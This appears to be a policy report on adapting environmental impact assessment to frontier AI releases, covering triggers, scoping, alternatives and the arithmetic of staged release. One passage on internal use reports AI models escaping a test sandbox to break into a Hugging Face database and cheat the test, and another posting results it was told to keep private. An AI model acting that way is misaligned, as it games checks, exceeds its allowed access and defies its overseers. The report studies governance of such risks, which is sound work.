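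California adds a revenue test. The heaviest duties in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This covers companies that can afford a review, and counting affiliates stops them from escaping the duties by moving a model into a small subsidiary. The test misses a new laboratory that has billions from investors but hardly any sales. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay for a review, but a weak indicator of which models need one.

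### Capability, changes and the form of release

A capability trigger is based on what the model can do, so it can catch a small, efficient model that a compute trigger would miss. The classified cyber test under the US executive order is one such trigger. A capability trigger works only if somebody thinks of the right test and the model performs at its full ability during it. The result also arrives late, when the developer is nearly ready to release.

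Officials can also narrow a capability trigger by choosing which models to test. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites people familiar with the matter, interviewed by Politico, who said the federal vetting would focus on top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. But a cheap model may have the hacking skills of last year's best one, and foreign models would not be vetted at all.

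NTIA, the telecommunications agency, recommends audits especially for closed models that are more capable than the advanced models anyone can download. This relative test has practical appeal because delaying a new model protects few people if it can do nothing dangerous that a free one can't. But each open release raises the threshold for review, so a dangerous open model would exempt its closed competitors.

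Material changes after release are the hardest to define. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold, as the Commission intended in order to spare small firms.

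For a public review, a threshold of a third of the original compute is far too high. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model may need only a tiny fraction of that compute, and a company that raises its request limit, as in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, uses none. The definition should therefore refer to what users can do, and include new tools, higher limits, weaker filters and new groups of users. It should also cover significant new information. As GAO explains, such information sometimes required US agencies to supplement an environmental statement even if the project had not changed.

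The form of release is the easiest trigger for review to apply, because anyone can see whether a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Publishing them is irreversible, so it deserves review at a somewhat lower level of capability than a hosted release does. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. However, a rule based only on published weights would have missed Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which both stayed on hosted servers.

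De Mooy would use compute, or a classified test, only as an administrative screen. She would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for material changes after training, incident reports, the form of the release and the number of people the release reaches, and would let officials update the criteria. Her list is sensible, but each added trigger brings in more releases that turn out not to need a review.

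### What a second trigger costs

As an invented example, suppose developers make 200 releases a year, counting new models and major changes, and 10 of them merit a public review. A compute trigger flags 40 releases and catches 7 of the 10. If the regulator adds a capability trigger, the two together flag 60 and catch 9.

| | Compute only | Compute and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Releases flagged | 40 | 60 |
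| Flagged releases that merit review | 7 | 9 |
| Share of the 10 caught | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Share of flags that were right | 7 ÷ 40 = 17.5% | 9 ÷ 60 = 15% |
| Flagged unnecessarily | 33 | 51 |
| Missed | 3 | 1 |

Adding the second trigger lowers the share of correct flags only slightly, from 17.5 to 15 per cent, but just 2 of the 20 flags it adds (10 per cent) are correct. The regulator therefore has to examine nine releases that do not merit review for each additional one that does. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a release that merits review and how burdensome each flag is.

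The regulator can control how much staff time each flag takes. Suppose a full review takes 40 staff-weeks and a short check takes 2. Fully reviewing all 60 flagged releases would take 2,400 staff-weeks. If each flag leads only to a short check, and the checks correctly pick out the 9 releases that need a full review, the total is 60 × 2 + 9 × 40 = 480. The compute trigger alone, handled the same way, would need 360. Adding the second trigger therefore takes 120 more staff-weeks and catches two more releases, with 80 of those weeks spent on their full reviews. This is a strong argument for broad triggers followed by a short check, as in the US system, although real checks will sometimes dismiss a release that needed a full review.

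A real regulator would not know that 10 releases merited review, because nobody examines releases that set off no trigger. It could check a random sample, but if there were one serious case among 140 unflagged releases, a sample of 20 would have only a one in seven chance of including it. Incident reports would help, but only after some harm or a near miss.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has a working model for the short check. Federal departments that want to automate an administrative decision, such as who gets a benefit, must complete the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover topics such as the data, the effect on people's rights and health, and whether the decision can be reversed.

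The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 per cent or more

Higher levels bring stricter requirements. For example, systems at levels II to IV need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the final result and updates it when the system's functions or scope change.

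A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at level III. With 62 mitigation points, the fewest that qualify, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to level II. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the mitigation points, so a department can consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction if it earns at least 62 of the other 67.

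The scores look more exact than they are, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) warned that errors in them or misreadings of them can create new risks. For frontier AI, the most serious flaw is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. That may be tolerable for a benefits system with a narrow purpose, but the developer of a frontier model often doesn't know what the model can do, and this rule would make the release look safer because of that ignorance. An AI version should therefore give unknown answers the highest score.

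The tool was also designed to score a particular use by a particular department, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its developer has not planned. The procedure can still be reused, with published questions, a published result and a second round before launch. A regulator should check the answers, because Canadian departments fill in the form about their own projects.

### Splitting a release into small steps

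Every threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. An AI developer can divide a release into steps that each look minor, just as a road builder can apply for ten short sections instead of one motorway.

Courts and regulators have dealt with project splitting for decades. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because its size thresholds, including those for peat extraction, let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects. US regulations from 1978 did not allow an agency to make an action insignificant by breaking it into small parts. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2010) likewise limits exclusions from assessment to actions without significant effects "individually or cumulatively". In 2014, a US federal appeals court found that the energy regulator had wrongly assessed one gas pipeline upgrade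 separately from three connected upgrades on the same line.

US law has since become looser. The 1978 rule is no longer in force, nor are the rest of the council's regulations, and in 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to leave separate projects out of a review. The usual test, which came from the courts, is whether a part would make sense without the others. A bridge with no road at one end, for example, would fail it.

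A developer could easily split a release like Model M's. The developer could describe stage 1 as an evaluation by 50 organisations, stage 2 as a new sales channel for an existing model, and stage 3 as a change to the terms of access. Each description is more or less true, but under the plan each stage depends on the one before, and the developer's aim from the beginning is to sell a general assistant. So the regulator should screen the whole sequence once, before stage 1, by asking what everyone who will eventually have access could do with the model.

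After that, a stage that opens on the planned terms needs no new screening. The regulator should screen the plan again if the developer wants to make a material change, such as admitting 500 organisations to stage 1, allowing customers to fine-tune the model or publishing the weights. It should do the same after a serious incident, or if a test reveals an unexpected ability. The Council on Environmental Quality described a similar arrangement in 2014 guidance on large programmes, with one review of the whole programme, narrower reviews of later steps, and supplements when new information appears.

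This rule works less well when the developer has no complete plan. In April 2026, a regulator could not have screened a general release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was not proposing one. But the regulator could have recorded the limits Anthropic announced and treated any step beyond them as a material change.

Developers can also split compute, which existing laws handle fairly well. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, SB 53 counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses its threshold. The European Commission likewise treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. The gap arises when the compute is split between companies. Three firms could each modify a model in turn using 30 per cent of the original compute. Together they would add 90 per cent, but none would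 exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission could still act, because that threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly.

### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer usually has a model running in-house well before stage 1. SB 53 does not count this as deployment, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must still cover internal use in their public frameworks. They must also send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

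The EU goes further. The European Commission considers a model to have been placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer support would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps to build its successor would.

Two incidents in July 2026 showed that a model can harm people who have no access to it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards tried to cheat on a test by escaping its isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Another unreleased model posted its results on the internet despite an instruction to keep them private. Internal users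 may also have more dangerous versions of models than customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, stresses that developers can apply internal models to especially valuable work, such as automating AI research. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

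The main objection to requiring public consultation for every internal run is that developers could never write the plan. They run experiments every day, and they need to test a model to produce the evidence for any review. But excluding all testing from review would also be a mistake, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

A reasonable compromise is to exclude short experiments run in isolation, but to screen extensive internal use and tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. The regulator could screen these confidentially and publish only its decision. If Model M's developer plans to let 2,000 employees use the model for two months before the first outside organisation gets access, those months are the real first stage, and the plan should list them as stage 0 with its own gate.

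## Scoping: which effects the review should cover

After a regulator decides that a release needs a review, scoping determines which effects the review will study and, usually, how deeply to study each one. This selection is necessary because a frontier model could affect hospitals, elections, wages, electricity use and much else, and no review could examine all of that before a launch.

### How scoping works

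In US environmental law, scoping begins with a public notice that an agency will prepare a full impact statement. Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act has required this notice to ask for comments on the project's impacts and alternatives. The agency reads these first comments and lists the significant issues to study in depth. Under the regulations withdrawn in 2025, it also had to explain briefly why it was leaving out the others.

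The EU's procedure is less open. A developer can ask the authority for an opinion on scope. The authority must consult other public bodies before giving one, but the Directive does not require it to consult the public at this stage. People may therefore first see the scope when the finished report comes out.

For Model M, the developer could publish its deployment plan with a draft list of effects, and anyone could propose additions for three weeks. The regulator would then publish the final list and a record of the effects it left out. For each omission, the record should give the reason and the evidence that would lead the regulator to reconsider. Without this record, a commenter cannot tell whether the regulator rejected an effect or never thought of it.

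The list of effects limits what later comments can achieve. Suppose an illustrator writes in before stage 3 to say that she would lose most of her commissions if the model became generally available. If the list includes effects on jobs, the regulator should have some evidence about them and has to address her point. If it doesn't, the regulator can reply in one line that her comment is outside the scope, and nobody will have designed an alternative that reduces the effect, because the comparison of alternatives uses the same list.

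### What the EU Code and SB 53 count as risks

Existing rules for frontier AI already set a scope for developers' own assessments. The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

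Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in areas that include public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer is the first to judge whether such a risk is systemic. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

California's SB 53 is narrower and more exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would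 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The oversight condition matters for Model M, whose main danger is its ability to find software flaws. If the model attacked a payment network on its own and caused $2 billion in damage, the definition would cover it. If a criminal directed the same attack step by step, the definition might not cover it, because a human was overseeing the model. The EU Code covers help with such attacks in either case. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would also cost $2 billion, but they would be hard to call a single incident.

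Effects on jobs fall outside SB 53, since a lost job is neither an injury nor damage to property. The EU Code could cover them as risks to society as a whole, but only if the developer judged them systemic. Harm to a particular community can be too small for either definition. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice in one minority language might injure a few hundred people, one at a time. Neither definition is designed to cover the combined effect of several developers releasing models at once, because each developer assesses its own model.

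These omissions are defensible in rules about extreme risks, especially since other laws cover employment and discrimination. But a public review that used the same definitions would exclude many of the comments people would probably want to make.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that an impact is a measure people construct so that an institution can act on it, and that there is therefore no neutral list of impacts for an expert to find. In this account, the measure stands in for a harm that somebody experiences. For example, an environmental assessment typically estimates how much a project will raise pollutant levels in a river, but not the illnesses that follow or the loss of a place to swim.

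A review can measure effects that are far removed from the actual harm. In 2018, the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, using the recognised international lists of rights. It found, for instance, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention that 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, a refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of contributing to.

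Frontier AI has a similar gap. Developers mostly set their limits by capability, such as how well a model performs hacking tasks, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability is a fairly good proxy for the risk of cyberattacks, but testing only the model reveals little about its effects on discrimination or wages.

Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "assessor's regress". An assessment is supposed to produce a list of harms, but one needs a complete list to know whether the assessment has covered them all. They argue that nobody can solve this alone. A company tends to define compliance in its own terms and to notice what its instruments already measure. A regulator lacks close contact with the people affected. Journalists and outside auditors usually cannot see inside the system or order changes to it. They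 would therefore have all these groups and the affected communities agree on what to assess, and would pay the communities for their expertise. Somebody must also have the power to demand changes.

For scoping, this means that affected people should help to write the list before being asked to comment on it. The Myanmar case shows that an expert list can miss the most important harm, but the paper does not test whether jointly written lists miss less. In its other main example, a Pennsylvania county's tool for screening reports of child abuse, it is fairly clear which families are affected. It is much harder to know whom to invite for a general-purpose model. Even for self-driving cars, one technical standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. They also cite evidence that involving such groups leads to fairer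 definitions of the problem, though methods for involving them remain limited and little used.

A panel of about 20 people could still improve Model M's list within a few weeks. It might include hospital IT staff, free software maintainers, representatives of a trade union and a consumer group, and speakers of languages in which the developer has done little testing. The panel would not represent everyone, but it would catch omissions that are obvious to the people affected.

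### The case for a narrow scope

Adding effects to a list is much easier than removing them. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) cites an average length of 700 pages for US impact statements, although the regulations set a limit of 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Statements for British offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013, which is more than any decision-maker reads.

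Bond and colleagues blame fear of litigation, since studying an unimportant effect usually costs far less than defending its omission in court. This fear has some basis. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*, people who sue over an impact statement often claim that it did not adequately assess direct, indirect or cumulative impacts.

Bond and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to drop chapters on effects that another agency already controls. If a factory needs a licence to discharge waste into a river, the water agency can refuse a harmful discharge, so the impact statement need not cover it. The second is an annual charge on the developer for each effect that stays in scope, to pay for monitoring and managing it. The charge would give developers a financial reason to keep the scope small, which would help offset the fear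 of lawsuits. The authority would still decide the final scope, so a developer could not drop the expensive effects on its own.

The first change depends on other laws that mostly do not exist for frontier AI. Bond and colleagues describe their paper as a conceptual thought piece for countries with well-developed environmental law, and they do not yet consider its approach realistic for effects that cross borders. A European review of Model M could perhaps leave privacy to the data protection authorities, which have real powers, but no agency has a licensing process that covers illustrators losing their jobs.

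The charge also has a drawback, because an authority would no longer have to monitor an effect it leaves out, whereas a staged release relies on monitoring to reveal what nobody predicted. Their point about length does apply to AI, because an official with 30 days to decide will not read 10,000 pages either.

The US Supreme Court has also narrowed what a review must cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that a group of Utah counties and a railway company wanted to build to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, did not analyse the effects of extra drilling in the basin or of refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court found this omission unlawful in 2023, because the Board could refuse the line and the line was meant to increase oil production.

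The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0 on 29 May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not study other projects that are separate in time or place, or projects that third parties would start and the agency does not regulate. Courts must also largely defer to the agency on how far the review should extend. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the judgment, blamed stricter courts for driving cautious agencies to write ever longer statements. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2025) also links litigation to wider, slower and more expensive reviews.

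Agencies may still look further if they choose, and distant effects of the project itself can remain in scope, such as polluted water that harms fish many miles downstream. The scope of an AI review would depend largely on whether a customer's use of the model is more like the polluted water or the oil wells. A developer could argue that customers are third parties who act later and elsewhere, so their actions are a separate project. If that argument succeeded, the review would have little to study except the data centre. SB 53 and the EU Code avoid this problem by including the model's help with weapons in their definitions. A law on public review should likewise cover foreseeable use and misuse.

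Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but offered a more useful test, based on the agency's powers. If the law does not let an agency reject or change a project because of a harm, the agency need not study that harm. Under this test, a regulator that could restrict a release only on security grounds would not have to study its effects on jobs. Anyone who wanted the review to cover jobs would first have to persuade the legislature to widen the regulator's powers.

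### What a narrow scope can hide

Narrow reviews can each be accurate and still miss a serious harm. Kranz and Perls note that the Supreme Court assumed, without evidence, that other agencies would review the separate projects, and did not consider that more and more projects may be exempt. Federal regulations required agencies to consider certain cumulative effects for most of the time between 1978 and 2024. In its 2025 guidance, the White House told agencies to avoid the concept.

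Suppose software owners can repair 1,000 critical flaws a month, and three developers release frontier AI models in the same month that each find 600. Reviewers who assess each model separately would correctly conclude that owners can repair the 600 flaws it finds. But if none of the flaws overlap, the three models together find 1,800, and 800 known flaws remain unrepaired at the end of the month.

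The choice of baseline can hide a gradual build-up of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model. If each of 12 successive releases adds 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, reviews that compare each release only with its predecessor will never show an increase above 5 per cent, but the total risk will have risen by about 80 per cent (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). A review should therefore also compare the model's risk with the level at a fixed date.

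Covering the whole industry in every developer's review would produce the reports that Bond and colleagues complain about. It would be better for the regulator to examine the shared effects in one joint study, perhaps every six months, and attach the results to each review. There is a precedent in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 case cited by Kranz and Perls, in which the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and have a cumulative impact on a region. Effects on jobs also belong mainly in the joint study, because delaying one assistant protects few jobs if customers can buy another. Developers would have to tell the regulator their planned release dates, which they would probably want kept confidential.

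### Scoping Model M

A practical test for each proposed effect is whether a plausible finding about it could change a stage, a safeguard or a gate. Electricity use would probably fail this test for Model M, since none of the three stages depends on it. The table lists six effects worth studying, two of which also need the joint study. Each cell shows whether evidence from an earlier stage could help assess that effect.

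| Effect | Stage 1: 50 vetted organisations | Stage 2: anyone who pays | Stage 3: general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and unexpected failures | No, only laboratory tests | Yes | Yes |
| Backlog of unrepaired software flaws | No, only laboratory tests | Yes, from the flaws found in stage 1 | Yes |
| Attacks by malicious users | No, only laboratory tests | No, vetted users are not typical attackers | Partly, as skilled attackers may go unnoticed |
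| Jobs | No | Partly, if the 50 organisations report changes in staffing | Partly, though 60 days is short |
| Harm to particular communities | No | No, unless the 50 include organisations that serve them | Partly, if complaints record language and group |
| Several developers releasing at once | No | No, without other developers' data | No, without other developers' data |

Only four of the 12 cells for stages 2 and 3 contain a plain yes, and all four concern effects that the developer would probably have studied anyway. The evidence is weakest for the effects that outsiders are most likely to raise. The regulator can improve some of this evidence with little effort, for instance by adding a hospital that serves a minority-language community to the first 50 organisations.

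The regulator should reopen the list at each gate, but only for effects that the previous stage has revealed or made more serious. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that the types of impact an assessment can identify depend on when it takes place. An assessment before launch has to rely on test results and earlier uses of similar systems.

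Most of the list still has to be ready before stage 1, because scoping also determines what the developer measures. If the regulator adds jobs to the list only at the second gate, the 50 organisations will have used the model for a month without anyone recording how many people they employed at the start.

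## Comparing alternatives with the developer's preferred plan

Once the regulator has settled the list of effects, it can compare the developer's plan with other ways of releasing the model and with not releasing it. In its 1978 regulations, the Council on Environmental Quality called the comparison of alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement".

Developers of frontier AI mostly study one deployment plan. Some now justify a release with a safety case, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. Model M's developer could write a sound safety case for its three stages and still miss a plan that helps customers just as much with half the risk. Companies in other safety-critical industries come closer to comparing alternatives, because they often have to show that they cannot reasonably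 reduce the risk any further.

### What US and EU law require

The original US Act required agencies to describe "alternatives to the proposed action" and left it at that. Congress rewrote the clause in June 2023. Under the current text, in *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, a full impact statement must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives". These have to be technically and economically feasible and to meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The agency must also analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead, which is known as the no-action alternative. (Read literally, the sentence requires even the no-action alternative to meet the proposal's purpose. It hardly ever can, so the sensible reading treats it as a separate baseline.)

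The amendment put the no-action alternative into the Act itself, so it remains in law now that the council has withdrawn its regulations. But the amendment also let a project's sponsor exclude a rival option by calling it infeasible or saying that it does not serve the project's purpose. Under the old regulations, an agency had to explain briefly why it had eliminated an option, and an option could count as reasonable even if the applicant disliked it or could not carry it out.

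Impact statements must list a project's irreversible commitments of resources, and in 2023 Congress narrowed this to federal resources. Publishing a model's weights is about as irreversible as a commitment can be, but it uses up no federal resources, so a law on AI releases should return to the earlier, broader wording.

The European Union (2014) strengthened its rule on alternatives by amending the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive. Developers previously had to give only an outline of the main alternatives. They must now describe the reasonable alternatives they studied and give the main reasons for their choice, taking environmental effects into account. An annex also requires them to outline how the environment would probably develop without the project, which is the closest the Directive comes to a no-action alternative.

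The duty is weak because it covers only alternatives "studied by the developer". In *Holohan*, a case about an Irish road scheme, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018, on the older wording, that a developer must report the effects of the main alternatives it studied as well as those of the chosen option (Environmental Law Reports, 2019). This applies even to an alternative the developer rejected early, though the report need not cover it in the same depth. A developer can therefore lawfully keep an alternative out of the report only by not studying it. Polish law limits this more. According to In Principle's *What is a "reasonable alternative" for a development project?*, a law firm's guide, a report there must normally present at least three variants: the developer's own proposal, a reasonable alternative, and the alternative that is best for the environment.

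The EU demands more of public plans, such as regional transport plans, than of single projects. Under a separate directive from 2001, the authority must identify, describe and evaluate the reasonable alternatives, and describe what would probably happen without the plan. De Moor (2012), in *Improving methods for developing and analyzing alternatives*, a master's thesis on the EU rules, explains that less is required of projects because, by the time somebody proposes one, earlier decisions may already have settled its site and ruled out the more basic alternatives. A deployment plan that covers a whole class of models is closer to a public plan in this respect, so the stricter duty would suit it better.

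US and EU law require the authority to have the comparison of alternatives available when it decides, but neither obliges it to choose the least harmful option.

### How a comparison becomes a formality

Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, found that US agencies' choice of which alternatives to analyse could be subjective and arbitrary, even though the analysis itself had to be rigorous. The choice often reflected narrow objectives, the agency's own agenda and a preference for the action it had already proposed. Agencies could overlook environmentally better options or drop them informally before the analysis began. The assessment typically started after an agency had become attached to a particular project, and the public often joined too late to have much influence on the design of the alternatives.

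De Moor lists twelve problems drawn from Steinemann's article. For example, a sponsor may propose a project first and then define a problem that it would solve. Planners rely on standard solutions, deliberately make competing options less attractive, and give little thought to options that require no new construction.

Such a list shows what can go wrong but not how often, though other reviewers found similar problems. The World Bank's *Analysis of Alternatives in Environmental Assessment* (1996) found that assessments often dealt with alternatives inadequately, and that many only reduced the impacts of a design already chosen. In a study of how well the US Act was working, the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had in effect decided, without having examined the full range of alternatives. This evidence is old and mostly about public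 works. But a company that has spent heavily on training a model is probably at least as attached to its plan as a highway department is, and De Moor thinks the analysis is especially superficial in the private sector.

The comparison is worthless if the developer defines the plan's purpose so narrowly that only one option fits. If Model M's developer states the purpose as "to make Model M generally available within 91 days", every alternative fails by definition. If the purpose is to provide a good general assistant and to help software owners fix flaws in their software, at least four or five release options could serve it in whole or in part. The regulator should therefore settle the purpose during scoping, when outsiders can still object to it.

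A developer can also include weak alternatives to make its own plan look better. Model M's plan looks moderate next to "publish the weights tomorrow" and "never release anything", but hardly anyone would choose either. Reviewers can check whether each alternative includes the best safeguards available to it and enough detail for somebody to carry it out. De Moor notes that reports often examine the sponsor's proposal closely and the alternatives only superficially. A developer that has run 40 tests on its own plan and none on a reduced version of the model has not really compared the two.

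Options that the developer dropped before it published anything are harder to deal with. A team might consider limiting Model M to vetted users for a year, reject the idea because of sales targets, and never mention it again. The International Association for Impact Assessment advises developers to document how they generated their alternatives and which ones they considered in each phase of a project. For a frontier model, this could be a one-page log with dates and reasons. Nobody outside the company could be certain the log was complete, but leaving an option out would be a false statement to a regulator, which most company lawyers take seriously.

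### The options for releasing a frontier model

*Alternatives in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez-de-Salamanca, 2025) sorts alternatives into seven groups: implementation, spatial, timing, functional, design, constructive and operational. Most of these have a counterpart in software. Delay is a timing alternative, a launch in one region is a spatial one, and a version with fewer abilities is a functional one. The classification is mainly useful for spotting missing alternatives. If the alternatives in a plan differ only in date, for example, the developer has not considered other options for what to release or to whom.

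The table compares, for Model M, the seven basic options for a frontier model. The entries are judgements that a real review would have to test.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Reversibility | What it would teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None for customers, and the flaws stay unfound | None from outside users, but internal use and theft remain possible | Full, since the developer can release later | Only what laboratory tests and internal use show |
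| Delay of six months | The same benefits, later | Lower if somebody uses the time to improve safeguards or repair software | Full | Nothing, unless somebody runs more tests |
| Vetted users only | Most of the repairs, few of the sales | Low, mainly accidents and stolen accounts | High, with few customers to disrupt | How the model fails in honest use |
| Filtered interface for anyone who pays | Most of the sales | Moderate, from users who get past the filters | Fairly high, since the developer can close accounts | How people try to misuse it |
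| Reduced capability, with no working attacks | Nearly everything an ordinary customer wants, but less for defenders | Low, if the removal holds | Fairly high | Whether users can recover the missing skill |
| General availability | The widest use | The highest of the hosted options | Lower, as many people come to depend on it | Rare failures and effects on society, after exposure |
| Open weights | Wide use, outside research and no dependence on one company | Potentially the highest, as users can strip out the safeguards | None | A great deal, but the developer cannot act on it |

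The developer learns the most from the options that expose the most people to risk, which is the main reason to go through several of them in order, as Model M's plan does. The real alternatives to the plan are therefore other sequences and combinations. An obvious one is to sell the reduced version to the public while vetted security teams keep the full model. This would serve both customers and defenders, and OpenAI's access tiers for GPT-6 Astra already do something similar with refusals. The developer would have to maintain two versions, and users might recover the skill removed from the public one. This is still a serious alternative, and Model M's developer did not include it in its plan.

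Someone has to study the options the developer would rather not carry out, and De Moor suggests dividing the work. The developer would study the no-action alternative and the alternatives it is willing to adopt, and a public body or specialist institution would study the rest. For Model M, the outside laboratory could test the reduced version if the developer were required to supply it. This would cost public money, and the two sets of tests would have to be similar enough to compare, but it still seems better than expecting a company to make a good case against its own product.

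### The arithmetic of staging

The choice between staging a release and opening it to everyone at once depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw
- d, the chance that stage one reveals the flaw if there is one
- H, the harm the flaw does after full release
- h, the harm it does in stage one
- B, the benefit of full release
- D, the cost of delay

Suppose a revealed flaw stops the release permanently. With an immediate release, the developer gets the benefit B whether or not there is a serious flaw, and a serious flaw, which has probability p, does its full harm H. The expected value is therefore B − pH.

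A staged release always costs D, and has three possible outcomes:

- There is no flaw (probability 1 − p), and the full release brings B.
- There is a flaw and stage one misses it (probability p(1 − d)), and the result is B − H − h.
- There is a flaw and stage one reveals it (probability pd), and the release stops. The result is −h.

Adding these up gives (1 − p)B + p(1 − d)(B − H) − ph − D, which multiplies out to B − pH + pd(H − B) − ph − D. The first two terms are the value of an immediate release. Staging is therefore better when the remainder is positive:

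p·d·(H − B) − D − p·h > 0

Catching a flaw avoids the harm H but also gives up the benefit B, so the first term contains H − B. The delay causes a loss D whether or not there is a flaw, and stage one causes the harm h whenever there is a flaw.

With p = 0.1, H = 1000, B = 100, D = 20 and h = 50, the expression becomes 90d − 25. Staging is ahead by 29 if stage one has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, but behind by 7 if the chance is 20 per cent. It breaks even at d = 25 ÷ 90, or about 0.28. A first stage that is bad at finding flaws can therefore be worse than no first stage, because it still delays everyone.

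The formula compares only two options, and it should always include a third, no release, with a value of 0. Otherwise, a company can always make staging look good by comparing it only with a reckless launch. If the chance of a serious flaw is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and d is 0.6, staging is worth −22 and immediate release −100. Staging is ahead by 78, but both options are worse than no release, so the developer should not release the model under either plan.

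The formula also rests on assumptions that are partly false. Developers can often repair a flaw and release the model later. If repairs cost nothing, catching a flaw would no longer sacrifice B, and staging would be ahead by 35 instead of 29. Stage one could also stop a sound model by mistake, and a one in ten chance of this would reduce staging's lead by 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. The formula leaves out any benefits during stage one, although Model M's first 50 organisations would be repairing software from the first day. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100, but many people would accept a certain loss well above 100 to avoid that risk.

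### Which inputs outsiders could dispute

Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number, and nobody has historical data on losing control of a model. The formula is therefore a poor way to reach a verdict, and more useful for finding out which disagreement matters. The table starts from the case where d is 0.6 and changes one input at a time.

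| Input | Assumed value | Staging stops being better if the value is | What an outsider might argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | below about 0.04 | Earlier models had more serious flaws than this |
| d | 0.6 | below about 0.28 | Vetted users will not find what criminals find |
| H | 1000 | below about 517 | The estimate leaves out small firms that cannot repair their software |
| h | 50 | above 340 | One of the 50 organisations runs a hospital network |
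| B | 100 | above about 583 | Customers already have assistants that are nearly as good |
| D | 20 | above 49 | Much of this is the developer's lost revenue |

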